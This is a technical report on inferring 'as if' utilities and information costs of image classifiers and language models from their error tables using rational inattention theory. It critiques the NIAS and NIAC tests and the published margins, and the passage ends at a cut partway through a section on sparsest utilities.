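# Inferring Utility Functions from Neural Network Behaviour under Noise

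## Why a classifier's mistakes do not reveal its preferences directly

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, and since at least 2021 researchers have applied the same reasoning to neural networks. They record how often a network gives each answer to each kind of input, usually under several noise levels or training settings. Then they compute a set of values and a cost of attention that would make those answers the best available. The result is only an "as if" description, because a network can behave exactly like an agent with certain values without containing anything that corresponds to them.

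Such a description is short. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, use a few hundred numbers to describe image classifiers that have hundreds of thousands or millions of weights. It also requires no access to a model's weights, so Zhao and Abdi (2026), in *Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory*, could fit one to commercial language models that outsiders can only query.

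### One error table, two explanations

Take an image classifier that has to label pictures as ships or trucks. An analyst shows it 1,000 of each. It labels 300 of the ships "truck" but only 100 of the trucks "ship". (The example is fictional and its figures are round, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

The truth about a picture is the *state*, and the label that the network gives is the *action*. The *error table* lists the probability of each action in each state:

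| State | Answer "ship" | Answer "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Truck | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Machine-learning researchers call this a confusion matrix, and economists call it state-dependent stochastic choice data. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, traces the format to Weber's 1834 work, in which Weber put a different weight in each of a subject's hands and asked which felt heavier.

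The *prior* is the probability of each state before anyone has observed a signal or a label, here one half each. The *posterior* is the probability afterwards, and Bayes' rule supplies it. For a picture that the network has labelled "truck":

P(ship | "truck") = (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25

After the label "ship", the same calculation gives a probability of 0.875 that the picture shows a ship. These "revealed" posteriors follow from the prior and the error table alone, whatever the network computes internally.

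A *utility function* assigns a number to how good each answer is in each state. Let every wrong answer score 0, a correct "ship" score 1 and a correct "truck" score *w*, which is the value the analyst wants to know. The *expected utility* of an answer is its average score over the states, weighted by the posterior.

Suppose the network distinguishes ships from trucks poorly and has no preference between the two labels, so *w* = 1. Each picture produces one of two internal signals, and the network gives whichever label is more likely given that signal. Ships produce the ship-like signal 70% of the time, and trucks produce it 10% of the time. These assumptions produce the error table above, with every mistake coming from perception. Economists call the probability of each internal signal in each state an *attention strategy*; the term does not refer to the attention layers of a transformer.

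Now suppose instead that the network has better sight and favours trucks, with *w* = 4. Its pictures produce three signals:

| Signal | Probability if ship | Probability if truck | Posterior probability of a ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ship | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.875 |
| Probable ship | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Truck | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.06 |

After the signal "probable ship", the answer "ship" has an expected utility of 0.71 × 1 = 0.71, and the answer "truck" has 0.29 × 4, or about 1.14. So the network answers "truck" although a ship is more likely. It answers "ship" only after the clear signal, which occurs for 70% of ships and 10% of trucks, so the error table is the same as before. But this network could label 87.5% of the pictures correctly if it always gave the more likely label, compared with 80% for the poor-sighted network.

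Block and Marschak described this ambiguity for human choices in 1960, in a passage that Caplin takes as his starting point. Someone who picks sometimes one object and sometimes another may have trouble telling them apart, or may like them almost equally. Block and Marschak called the two causes "perceptibility and desirability", and wanted to separate them in order to predict what happens when one changes and the other does not. In the ship and truck example, the two causes lead to different predictions. If the score for a correct "ship" doubles and the signals stay the same, the poor-sighted network's table does not change. The truck-favouring network switches its answer to "ship" after the signal "probable ship", so it now mislabels 5% of ships instead of 30%, and 20% of trucks instead of 10%.

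Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy studied twenty versions of VGG16, a well-known image classifier, each trained for a different length of time. They computed a utility of 170.69 for correctly labelling a truck and 1.43 for correctly labelling a ship, and concluded that the architecture's priority for trucks is about 100 times higher. With a different schedule for reducing the size of the training steps, the order reversed, to 145.99 for ships and 11.90 for trucks. If these utilities measure a preference for one class over another, that preference can reverse with a detail of the training schedule.

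### Revealed preference and rational inattention

The idea that choices are evidence of what the chooser maximises is called *revealed preference*. Samuelson proposed it in 1938 for purchases, arguing that the theory of utility should be judged by what it implies for observable choices, without appeal to inner feelings. In 1967 Afriat extended the approach to finite sets of data, so that an analyst can test whether any utility function would make a list of observed purchases optimal and, if so, construct one.

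Inferring preferences from choices works as long as the chooser knows what is on offer. Caplin gives the example of a person who picks an orange when an apple was also available. The choice is good evidence of the person's taste only if they noticed the apple. A fully informed utility maximiser that is never indifferent between answers would always give the same answer in a given state, so its error table would contain only ones and zeros. If we treated the classifier's labels as fully informed choices, the 70% of ships it labels "ship" would reveal one preference and the other 30% would reveal the opposite one.

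*Rational inattention* is a theory of where such mistakes come from. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that actions can depend on observations only through a channel of limited capacity, in the sense that Claude Shannon gave the word in information theory. Many later models put a price on information instead of a hard limit. The agent then picks the attention strategy that maximises

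expected utility − λ × mutual information

Mutual information is the average amount by which the signal reduces uncertainty about the state, and λ is the utility the agent gives up for each unit of it. When a ship and a truck are equally likely, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which one a picture shows, and the fictional classifier's answers remove about 0.30 of that bit. Removing more would mean fewer mistakes but would use up more utility. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2016) explains that an agent of this kind may act differently in seemingly identical situations, and that its pattern of mistakes depends on its prior and on λ.

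The subtracted term is the *information cost*. It can be mutual information, but methods in this field often leave its form open. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy interpret it as the computing effort that goes into learning accurate image features. However, they calculate it using only error tables and a prior, so it need not match computing time, energy or money.

Rational inattention also excludes the truck-favouring network as described above, because that network distinguishes "probable ship" from "truck" but gives the same answer to both. If making distinctions takes effort, an optimal agent would merge two signals that lead to the same action. Caplin notes that analysts can therefore identify each signal with the action it leads to, which lets them infer an attention strategy directly from an error table. The assumption is reasonable for a person with limited time, but less obviously so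 for a classifier, whose inner layers may well carry distinctions that the final label discards. The method would underestimate how much information such a classifier extracts.

### Why analysts vary the environment

Merging the signals still does not determine *w*. When the network answers "truck", the posterior is 0.75 for a truck and 0.25 for a ship, so "truck" is the better answer as long as 0.75*w* is at least 0.25. When it answers "ship", the posterior is 0.125 for a truck and 0.875 for a ship, so "ship" is the better answer as long as 0.125*w* is at most 0.875. Any *w* between one third and seven therefore fits, which means the network could value a correct "ship" up to three times as much as a correct "truck", or a correct "truck" up to seven times as much as a correct "ship".

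Adding an information cost does not narrow this range if the analyst can choose the cost freely, because the analyst can set it to zero for the observed attention strategy and prohibitively high for every more precise one. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy compare this to fitting a line to a single point, through which infinitely many lines pass.

A stronger assumption does produce a single number. If the cost is λ times mutual information, the optimal choice probabilities take a known form, which Matějka and McKay derived in 2015:

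P(action | state) = P(action) × exp(utility / λ) / (the sum of the same product over all actions)

Here P(action) is the overall frequency of the answer, 0.6 for "truck" and 0.4 for "ship". Solving for the utilities gives a correct "truck" a value of 1.79λ and a correct "ship" a value of 1.25λ, so *w* is about 1.43. These exact values depend on the assumed shape of the cost, and the fit is perfect by construction because two free parameters reproduce two free entries of the table. The scale is also undetermined, since doubling λ and both utilities leaves every probability unchanged. Zhao and Abdi have the same limitation with language models, where they estimate the ratio of reward to λ and set the reward to 1 to report λ by itself.

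Utilities that fit a classifier's behaviour perfectly in one setting can also fail to predict it in another. The optimality conditions of Caplin and colleagues imply that an optimal agent never chooses some options when they are too unlikely to be worth considering. With the utilities just computed, such an agent would never answer "ship" once ships made up less than a quarter of the pictures. An ordinary trained classifier has fixed weights and labels each picture without knowing how many ships are in the test set, so its error rates for ships and for trucks would not change. The CIFAR-10 pictures that Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy used include 6,000 of every class, so this conflict does not arise in their data, but it would in a collection where some classes are rare.

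So analysts record behaviour in several *environments*, which are settings that differ in noise level, kind of distortion, training schedule, loss function or prompt. Caplin explains that rational inattention restricts how attention responds to incentives, and a single decision problem doesn't show that response. Adding environments helps only if something stays the same across them. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy assume that all the networks in a comparison share the prior and the information cost, and let the utilities differ. In a stricter version, the networks also share one utility function. Because the information cost is shared, the other networks could have adopted the attention strategy seen in one environment at the same cost. Comparing each network's strategy with these alternatives gives a set of inequalities that limit the possible utilities and costs.

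*Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) sets out conditions under which an analyst can recover both tastes and the unit cost of information without assuming a particular distribution for the tastes. The analyst needs one outside influence that shifts a known part of the payoff, and another that shifts the cost of information without changing that part of the payoff. The random differences in taste must be independent of both influences.

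Noise at best shifts the information cost. For a network, the nearest thing to a known payoff is the *loss function*, the quantity that training minimizes. Reversing its sign turns it into a utility function. An analyst who retrains a network under several known loss functions comes closer to the econometric ideal than one who only adds noise.

With language models, researchers can also estimate perception by asking the model what it believes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) have a model state the probability that a patient is ill and, separately, decide on a diagnosis. They need both because the same decision fits different losses under different beliefs. If the only options are "ill" and "not ill", a model that answers "ill" at a probability of 0.3 behaves as if a missed illness were at least 2.3 times as bad as a false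 alarm. At a probability of 0.6, the same answer fits any ratio above 0.67. How well this method separates beliefs from losses depends on how closely the stated probability matches the model's actual belief, which nobody can observe.

### Three kinds of noise

Studies in this field use the word "noise" for three different things, and they affect the inference differently.

*Training noise* is noise in the data a network learns from. In one experiment, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy added Gaussian noise of several strengths to the training data and trained classifiers at each strength. Each noise level therefore produces a different network with its own weights. These networks may differ in their perception and also in whatever serves as their utility function.

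*Input distortion* damages the network's inputs at test time without changing its weights. Zhao and Abdi altered each word in online comments with a probability that ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, giving eleven environments. They altered a word by scrambling, replacing, deleting or inserting characters. Because the weights stay the same, a constant utility function is easier to defend here than under training noise. The state is harder to define, because the correct answer is still the label of the original comment, but the damaged text may no longer contain the evidence for it. An error that no reader could have avoided should not count as inattention, so Zhao and Abdi add a hidden intermediate state to their model to represent what the distorted text still conveys.

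*Answer randomness* means that the same network gives different answers to the same input, as a language model can when it samples words. Yamin and colleagues represent it by adding a random term to the loss of each action, which economists call random utility. With the distribution they choose for that term, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−expected loss / β), where β sets the amount of randomness. This is close to the formula for rational inattention, where the randomness has a different source. According to *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017), costly information necessarily makes the optimal choice random, and under fairly simple assumptions the probabilities follow the same logit form that econometricians often assume. A good fit to this form therefore does not show whether the randomness came from unstable values or coarse perception.

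An error table can also contain probabilities when none of the three is present. Many image classifiers are deterministic, so they give the same picture the same label every time. The 30% in the ship row then reflects differences among the ships, because three in ten have features that always lead to the label "truck". Rational inattention treats this as if one agent looked at "a ship" and received an unlucky signal. Showing a network the same picture many times would distinguish the two cases, but an error table pools all the ships into one row.

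## A test that turns error tables into utilities and information costs

The inequalities that link several environments fall into two groups. Some concern the answers a network gives, and others concern how precisely it distinguishes the states. The analyst enters a prior and one error table for each environment, and a solver searches for utilities and information costs that satisfy every inequality. If no such values exist, the tables do not fit the theory. Otherwise, the values that satisfy the inequalities are the estimate. The version for image classifiers comes from *Interpretable Deep Image Classification using Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Jain, 2024).

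### The model

The model treats each network as a rationally inattentive agent. Before the agent sees a picture, it picks the attention strategy α that maximises expected utility minus an information cost C(α). After each signal, it updates its prior by Bayes' rule and gives the answer with the highest expected utility.

All agents in a comparison share the same states, answers, prior and cost function C, which can take any form. Each agent *k* has its own utility function u_k.

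The analyst observes only the prior and the error tables. Multiplying each row of network *k*'s error table by the prior probability of its state gives a joint table P_k, where P_k(x, a) is the probability that the state is x and the answer is a. For the ship and truck classifier, whose two states are equally likely, the joint probabilities are 0.35 and 0.15 for ships, and 0.05 and 0.45 for trucks.

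### No improving action switches

NIAS, or "no improving action switches", requires that for every network *k* and every pair of answers a and b

Σ_x p_k(x | a) × [u_k(x, a) − u_k(x, b)] ≥ 0

Here p_k(x | a) is the revealed posterior, the probability of state x given that the network answered a. The condition means that replacing every answer a with answer b never raises expected utility. This condition limited the value of a correct "truck" to between one third and seven times that of a correct "ship".

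An optimal agent must satisfy NIAS even if several signals lead to the same answer. The truck-favouring network from the earlier example answers "truck" after two signals. The probability of a ship is 71% after one and 6% after the other. "Truck" is the better answer after each signal, so it is also better on average. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often the signals occur, is the revealed posterior of 25%, so the analyst can check whether "truck" is better on average without knowing the signals.

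### No improving attention cycles

The other condition needs a measure of how useful one network's answers would be to an agent with different utilities. Let V(P, u) be the highest expected utility that an agent with utility function u can reach if it sees only the labels in table P and may respond to each label with any answer it likes:

V(P, u) = Σ_a max_b Σ_x P(x, a) u(x, b)

NIAC, or "no improving attention cycles", requires a cost c_k for each network's table such that for every pair of networks *k* and *j*

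V(P_k, u_k) − c_k ≥ V(P_j, u_k) − c_j

In words, no network would do better, by its own utilities, if it adopted another network's way of perceiving and paid the corresponding cost.

It is less obvious why an optimal agent must satisfy NIAC, because the analyst sees only labels, which can hide distinctions that the signals contained. In statistical terms, the error table is a *garbled* version of the true attention strategy, meaning that someone who knew the signals could reproduce the table without looking at the states again. Blackwell proved in 1953 that a garbled signal is never worth more than the original in any decision problem.

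Network *k* loses nothing when its signals are replaced by its own labels, because the labels already record its best answers. It may lose something when given network *j*'s labels instead of network *j*'s signals. Since network *k* preferred its own strategy to the full signals of network *j*, it must also prefer its own table to network *j*'s table, which gives the inequality.

The truck-favouring network illustrates both facts. Its expected utility is 2.15 whether we calculate it from the three signals or the two labels. An agent that values both classes equally would get 0.875 from the signals but only 0.80 from the labels.

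The word "cycles" comes from an equivalent form of the condition that doesn't involve costs. If we add up the inequalities around a loop of networks, in which each one takes the next one's strategy, every cost appears once on each side and cancels. The resulting condition is that exchanging strategies in this way cannot raise total expected utility. Conversely, if no such exchange raises the total, we can assign prices to the strategies so that each network's observed strategy maximizes its expected utility minus the price. Those prices can serve as the costs. Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Processing*, take this converse from a 1957 result by Koopmans and Beckmann on assigning resources to locations.

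### Why satisfying the inequalities is enough

NIAC compares each network only with the other networks in the data. The theory says something stronger: each network's attention strategy is the best of all possible strategies, including those that no network used. Pattanayak and colleagues close this gap by constructing a cost function from any solution of the inequalities:

C(P) = max over k of [c_k + V(P, u_k) − V(P_k, u_k)]

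For a strategy P that nobody used, each term in the brackets is the lowest cost that would stop network *k* from switching to P, so the largest term is enough to stop every network. For a strategy that network *k* did use, network *k*'s term equals c_k, and NIAC ensures that no other term is larger. The function therefore agrees with the costs in the solution, and every network's observed strategy is optimal under it.

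Error tables therefore satisfy NIAS and NIAC if and only if some set of rationally inattentive agents could have produced them. The formula sets the cost of an unobserved strategy just high enough that the networks still count as optimal.

Caplin and Dean show that choice data cannot be used to test three natural assumptions about costs: that more information never costs less, that ignoring the state is free, and that randomising between two strategies costs no more than the average of the two. If any cost function fits the data, then one that satisfies all three assumptions also fits. However, requiring that more information always costs strictly *more* can rule out data that satisfy both of the test's conditions. Caplin and Dean also prove that these two conditions stay the same if the agent gathers information in several steps and decides after each whether to continue. Passing the test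 therefore doesn't show whether the agent gathered information in one step or several.

### From known utilities to free ones

Afriat's 1967 test for purchases uses known prices to find a utility function. For attention, *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2015) introduced NIAS, which describes agents that correctly use whatever information they have, whether or not they chose it sensibly. Caplin and Dean added NIAC, also in 2015. Their main test reverses Afriat's setup by taking utilities as known, because the experimenter sets the prizes, and leaving only the information costs unknown.

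With known utilities, data can fail. In an example from Caplin and Dean, there are two equally likely states and two decision problems:

| | Prize for a correct answer in state 1 | Prize for a correct answer in state 2 | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10 | 20 | 2/3 |
| Problem B | 10 | 10 | 3/4 |

The person is less accurate in the problem with more at stake. The observed choices have a total expected utility of 10 + 7.5 = 17.5. Swapping the two attention strategies would raise the total to 11.25 + 6.67 = 17.92, so NIAC fails. The choices also imply contradictory costs. The choice in problem A makes sense only if the more accurate strategy costs at least 1.25 more, and the choice in problem B only if it costs at most 0.83 more.

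Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention*, prove that this test is closely related to Afriat's. An attention strategy corresponds to a basket of goods, expected utility to the satisfaction the basket provides, and "more information" in Blackwell's sense to "more of every good". Afriat's inequalities contain an unknown positive multiplier for each observation, and NIAC is the special case in which every multiplier equals 1.

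The multipliers let the analyst rescale the stakes of each problem. In Caplin and Dean's example, the data pass the more general test if the multiplier for problem B is at least 1.5 times that for problem A, meaning that a prize in problem B matters at least 1.5 times as much to the person as the same prize in problem A. NIAC rules out this explanation because it measures utility and information cost in the same unit across all problems.

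Pattanayak and colleagues then treat the utilities as unknown too, which is natural for a network because no experimenter pays it for correct answers. With 20 networks and 10 image classes, each network has a table of 100 unknown utilities and one unknown cost. That makes 2,020 unknowns, subject to 2,180 inequalities. The inequalities are convex, so standard software can solve them efficiently.

### Two networks and two descriptions

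For example, suppose two states are equally likely, and in each state network A answers correctly 90% of the time and network B 70%. A wrong answer has utility 0 for both networks, and a correct answer has utility v_A for network A and v_B for network B. NIAS holds for any positive v_A and v_B, because each answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

NIAC requires that neither network would gain by taking over the other's strategy:

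0.9 v_A − c_A ≥ 0.7 v_A − c_B

0.7 v_B − c_B ≥ 0.9 v_B − c_A

Rearranging gives

0.2 v_B ≤ c_A − c_B ≤ 0.2 v_A

The extra accuracy has the same information cost for both networks, and only network A acquired it, so v_A must be at least as large as v_B. In the model's terms, A "values accuracy more".

In the stricter version of the test, with one shared utility function u, the networks differ in a positive weight λ_k on the information cost. Network *k* then maximises expected utility minus λ_k × C. With a shared value *v* for a correct answer, the same data require

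λ_A (c_A − c_B) ≤ 0.2 v ≤ λ_B (c_A − c_B)

Now λ_A must be no larger than λ_B, and the conclusion is that A "pays less for information".

These are two descriptions of the same behaviour. Dividing an agent's whole objective by λ_k does not change which strategy is best, so an agent with utility u and cost weight λ_k acts like one with utility u / λ_k and a weight of 1. Data about answers therefore cannot distinguish the two. Network A might just have trained for longer, but the analyst would still have to record this as either a higher value or a lower cost.

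(The same conversion shows that a published formula needs care. To reconstruct the shared-utility cost function, one has to *divide* the utility differences by λ_k. Pattanayak and colleagues multiply by it, which is correct only if λ_k stands for a weight on utility instead of a weight on cost.)

### Set-valued estimates

Even after the analyst has settled on one description, many combinations of utilities and costs fit the two error tables perfectly. If v_A is 1, then v_B can be anything from just above 0 to 1, and the cost difference can be anything from 0.2 v_B to 0.2. The set of all combinations that satisfy the inequalities is a *set-valued estimate*. Pattanayak and colleagues warn against replacing it with a least-squares estimate, because that estimate does not make the observed answers optimal.

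Some of the freedom is a matter of units. The overall scale is arbitrary, as before, and adding the same amount to every cost leaves every inequality intact. An analyst can also add any number to the utilities of all answers in one state. If every answer to a picture of a ship became 5 points better, the differences between those answers would stay the same. The data can therefore only limit differences in utility between answers in the same state, relative to a chosen scale.

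The remaining freedom matters more, because in the two-network example the ratio v_A / v_B could be 1.01 or 1,000. Any figure for how many times as much network A values accuracy as network B would therefore reflect how the analyst picked one point from the set. Analysts often pick the *sparsest* solution, the one with the smallest sum of absolute utilities at a fixed overall scale. This gives a simple, readable table, but it does not make the chosen point more likely to be right than the others.

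### How little a pass shows

The solver can choose so many numbers freely that we should ask whether any set of error tables could fail the test. If every answer in every state is worth the same and all costs are equal, no agent can gain from changing anything, so the inequalities hold with equality for any data. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy note in their 2021 paper on image classifiers that the extreme case, in which all utilities and costs are zero, also passes the shared-utility test. The algorithm requires utilities above zero, which excludes that case but not the one in which every utility is 0.5.

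An analyst can exclude constant utilities by requiring the inequalities to hold by a positive margin, but this helps very little. The derivations in the rest of this subsection are original to this report.

Suppose there is one utility function u that satisfies NIAS strictly for every network in the comparison. For a classifier this is easy to find. Giving 1 point for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one is enough if, among the pictures that a network labels "ship", ships are the most common class, and likewise for every other label. Suppose also that no two joint tables are identical. Now write ⟨P, u⟩ for the sum of P(x, a) × u(x, a) over all cells, and ‖P‖² for the sum of the squared cells. For a small positive number δ, set

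u_k = u + δ P_k

c_k = ⟨P_k, u⟩ + (δ / 2) ‖P_k‖²

Each network thus receives the shared utilities plus a small bonus for whatever it already does most often.

If δ is small enough, the bonus is too small to change which answer is best after any label, so NIAS still holds strictly. For the same reason, an agent that took over another network's labels would follow them as they are. Its expected utility minus cost would be

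⟨P_j, u_k⟩ − c_j = δ ⟨P_j, P_k⟩ − (δ / 2) ‖P_j‖²

With its own table it gets (δ / 2) ‖P_k‖². The difference between the two is

(δ / 2) ‖P_k − P_j‖²

which is positive whenever the tables differ. NIAC therefore holds strictly for every pair, however many networks there are and whatever caused their differences.

For networks A and B, take δ = 0.1. The difference in utility between a correct and a wrong answer is then 1.04 for A and 1.02 for B, and their information costs differ by 0.206. NIAC requires the cost difference to lie between 0.204 and 0.208, so the networks pass the test with 0.002 to spare on each side. A 2% difference in the utility gap between correct and wrong answers is enough to explain a difference of 20 percentage points in accuracy.

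A different construction needs no shared utility function at all. Let r be the revealed posterior after answer a of network *k*, and set

u_k(x, a) = 2 r(x) − Σ r²

where the last term is the sum of the squared probabilities in r. This is the quadratic scoring rule, which can reward forecasters for stating honest probabilities. Let the cost of any table be the average of Σ r² over its answers. If an agent with these utilities has a posterior p and gives answer a, its expected utility minus the cost of that posterior is minus the squared distance between p and r. The best possible result is therefore zero, and network *k* reaches it with its own table.

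Every set of error tables passes in this way. Even a network that called every ship a truck and every truck a ship would pass, with utilities that reward those errors. If two answers of a network have the same revealed posterior, or if every posterior of one network also occurs in another, some inequalities hold only with equality. Such coincidences should be rare in error rates measured from different trained networks.

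When the utilities are free, the error tables also can't identify a single cost function. If the quadratic rule is replaced with a logarithmic one, in which u_k(x, a) is the logarithm of r(x), the same tables are optimal under a mutual-information cost, provided that no revealed posterior is zero. For the ship and truck classifier, a correct "truck" is worth 1.43 times a correct "ship" under the logarithmic rule, as before, and 1.29 times under the quadratic rule. Pattanayak and colleagues state that the set of estimates can shrink to a single point as the number of networks grows without limit, but this can't happen with free utilities, because both of these cost functions fit any number of networks perfectly.

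The shared-utility test sounds much more demanding, since it replaces 20 utility tables with one. However, its NIAC part excludes nothing either. Take any shared u that satisfies NIAS, and let J_k be the expected utility that network *k* obtains, with u positive so that every J_k is positive. Then set

c_k = J_k² / 2 and λ_k = 1 / J_k

The condition J_j − J_k ≤ λ_k (c_j − c_k) then reduces to 0 ≤ (J_j − J_k)², which is always true. Networks that reach a higher expected utility get a smaller weight on cost.

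The shared-utility test checks whether one non-constant utility function satisfies NIAS for all the networks. Networks can fail this test. If one network always labelled the pictures correctly and another always swapped the labels, no shared utilities could make both strictly better off with their own answers. But with two equally common classes, giving 1 point for each correct answer satisfies NIAS for every network that does better than chance.

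A pass should therefore not count as evidence that networks resemble rational agents. Pattanayak and colleagues are right that their classifiers behave equivalently to rationally inattentive utility maximisers in the sense of their theorem, but the theorem applies to any error tables when utilities are free.

### The margin

A more informative measure might be how comfortably the data pass. The *margin* is the largest number ε such that every inequality between different answers or different networks can hold with at least ε to spare. Because multiplying all utilities and costs by 10 would also multiply ε by 10, a margin means something only relative to the size of the utilities. Pattanayak and colleagues therefore report a ratio for K networks:

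R = ε × K / Σ_k ‖u_k‖²

where ‖u_k‖² is the squared size of a network's utility table. For the shared-utility test they divide ε by the squared size of the one shared table.

This ratio still depends on scale. If we multiply all utilities and costs by a number t, then ε is multiplied by t and the squared sizes by t², so R is divided by t. For networks A and B, with v_A = 1, v_B = 0.5 and a cost difference of 0.15, both NIAC inequalities hold with 0.05 to spare, and R is 0.04. If we halve every utility and cost, the inequalities hold with 0.025 to spare, but R rises to 0.08. The fit appears twice as good, even though the behaviour and the relative values are the same.

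As defined, then, R has no maximum, because smaller utilities always make it larger. The finite values that Pattanayak and colleagues publish must depend on some additional constraint or on the solver's settings. Their method for finding the sparsest solution fixes the sum of the squared sizes at K. With the same constraint, R would equal ε and comparisons would be meaningful. Dividing by the size instead of its square would also work.

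Pattanayak and colleagues point out that the margin reflects how informative the networks' answers are and is zero for networks that answer uniformly at random, so even a properly scaled margin does not measure rationality. NIAS holds with slack only if different labels indicate clearly different states, and NIAC does so only if the networks differ from each other, since two identical tables would need each cost to be lower than the other. A large margin therefore indicates that the networks are accurate and that their error tables are dissimilar, both of which an analyst can read directly from the tables.

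### Where evidence could come from

The theory can fail the test when the utilities are known. Suppose the analyst knows that a correct answer is worth more in the second of two problems than in the first. NIAC then requires accuracy in the second problem to be at least as high as in the first. If we knew, independently of the error tables, that a correct answer was worth more to network B than to network A, the two tables above would refute the theory.

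Caplin and Dean ran a test of this kind with 46 people. Each screen showed 100 balls, of which either 49 or 51 were red, and the prize for identifying the right number was $2, $10, $20 or $30. There was no time limit, so mistakes had to come from unwillingness to make the effort. If attention had been fixed in advance, accuracy would have been the same at every prize. Across their experiments, they found that people adjusted their attention to the incentives, broadly as the theory predicts.

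Varying known prizes also narrows the cost estimate a great deal. Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics*, compare an attentive person to a firm that produces more when the price rises. They scale all the payoffs of a task by a known factor and record the quality of decisions at each level. Under the theory, if someone makes a small improvement only once the factor reaches 5, that improvement must cost about 5 times as much per unit as one they already made when the factor was 1. Adding up these steps gives the total cost, just as a firm's supply curve gives its cost of production. In their experiment, the estimated costs were highly correlated with the time people took to decide, which is independent evidence that the costs correspond to something real. The free-utility test has no similar check.

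For networks, a training loss chosen by the analyst could serve as the known prize. Restricting the utilities can also help, as long as the restrictions rule out error tables that might plausibly occur. Setting the utility of every wrong answer to zero, for example, rules out little, because with two classes and one network it excludes only a classifier whose labels are worse than chance.

The other option is to predict behaviour that the analyst did not use in the fit. The constructions above can reproduce any tables, but they cannot predict behaviour in a new environment unless the analyst also assumes how utilities or costs change between environments. Pattanayak and colleagues make such an assumption when they predict the accuracy of classifiers at intermediate noise levels by interpolating between the fitted utilities. The success of this prediction depends on the interpolation as well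 as the economic model, so it needs to be compared with the simplest alternative, interpolating between the error tables themselves.

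## Image classifiers under varying training time and noise

Image classifiers were the first networks that researchers tested this way. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy released a preprint in 2021, and Pattanayak and colleagues published an extended journal version in 2024. They knew of no earlier work that used economics to analyse trained neural networks.

The results are best read as those of an early study. The main experiments use very small images and five architectures, all from 2015 or earlier, and it is unclear whether anyone has independently repeated them. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) later applied the same economic model to language-model agents whose utility function is unknown to their users, but it did not replicate these experiments.

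### 300 networks and their error tables

The images come from CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels. They show airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, with 6,000 of each. Pattanayak and colleagues trained the classifiers on 50,000 images and tested them on the other 10,000.

The five architectures are LeNet, AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-50 and Network-in-Network. For each one, the researchers compared 20 networks trained for 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 200 epochs (passes through the training pictures). They repeated this with three schedules for reducing the size of the training steps. The step size started at 0.01 and halved every 20 epochs in the fast schedule, every 30 in the medium one and every 40 in the slow one. Just before epoch 200, the steps in the slow schedule were 32 times as large as those in the fast schedule.

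This gives 15 comparisons of 20 networks each. Within each comparison, the environments differ only in training time, so the test treats a network trained for 10 epochs and one trained for 200 as two agents with the same information cost.

A classifier of this kind produces a probability for each class, called its softmax output, and its label is the class with the highest probability. To build the error tables, Pattanayak and colleagues averaged these probabilities over all test pictures of a class instead of counting labels. The tables therefore describe a hypothetical network that picks its label at random according to these probabilities.

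The difference can be large. Suppose a network gives every image of a ship a 70% probability of being a ship and 30% of being a truck. It labels every ship correctly, but its averaged table shows a 30% error rate for ships. If further training raises the 70% to 95%, the table's error rate falls to 5%, although the labels stay the same. In the economic model, this would count as closer attention or a stronger preference.

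### The margins

All 15 comparisons passed the test, both with separate utilities and with a shared utility function. The table shows the published margins, multiplied by 10,000:

| Architecture | Own utilities: fast | medium | slow | Shared utility: fast | medium | slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 30.34 | 35.14 | 37.97 | 4.72 | 4.65 | 5.11 |
| AlexNet | 32.10 | 34.98 | 40.60 | 3.21 | 3.91 | 4.62 |
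| VGG16 | 96.36 | 107.4 | 119.8 | 4.09 | 4.02 | 4.44 |
| ResNet-50 | 126.2 | 129.2 | 132.3 | 2.82 | 3.45 | 3.83 |
| Network-in-Network | 108.3 | 132.1 | 149.1 | 3.59 | 3.36 | 5.57 |

Pattanayak and colleagues describe these margins as large and conclude that the model with separate utilities fits substantially better, because its average margin is 87.45 compared with 4.09. They also note that this is expected, since 20 utility functions offer far more freedom than one. We therefore cannot learn anything about the networks from the better fit.

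Their text also swaps two averages. It gives 122.29 for LeNet and AlexNet and 35.18 for the other three architectures, but the individual values show that the deeper networks have the higher margins.

The paper calls the margin large, but compares it only with that of networks that answer uniformly at random, which would be zero. A more useful comparison would be with invented tables that have similar accuracy but shuffled errors. If those had equally large margins, the margin would have nothing to do with economic rationality.

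The margins do follow a pattern that has a simple explanation. If we add up the two NIAC inequalities for networks *k* and *j*, the costs cancel, and the margin ε has to satisfy

2ε ≤ ⟨P_k − P_j, u_k − u_j⟩

where the right-hand side multiplies the differences between the two joint tables by the differences between the two utility functions and adds up the results. Two networks with almost the same table therefore force the margin of the whole comparison towards zero. Under the fast schedule, training steps soon become tiny, so a network probably changes very little between epoch 190 and epoch 200. Under the slow schedule it can still change. With separate utilities, the margin rises from fast to medium to slow in all five architectures, as we'd expect if it mainly measures how much the tables differ. (The size of the utilities also affects these margins, so the explanation is not certain.)

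### How the sparsest utility works

The sparsest utility function is the one with the smallest sum of absolute values at a fixed scale. For the shared-utility test, Pattanayak and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the squares of the values to sum to 1.

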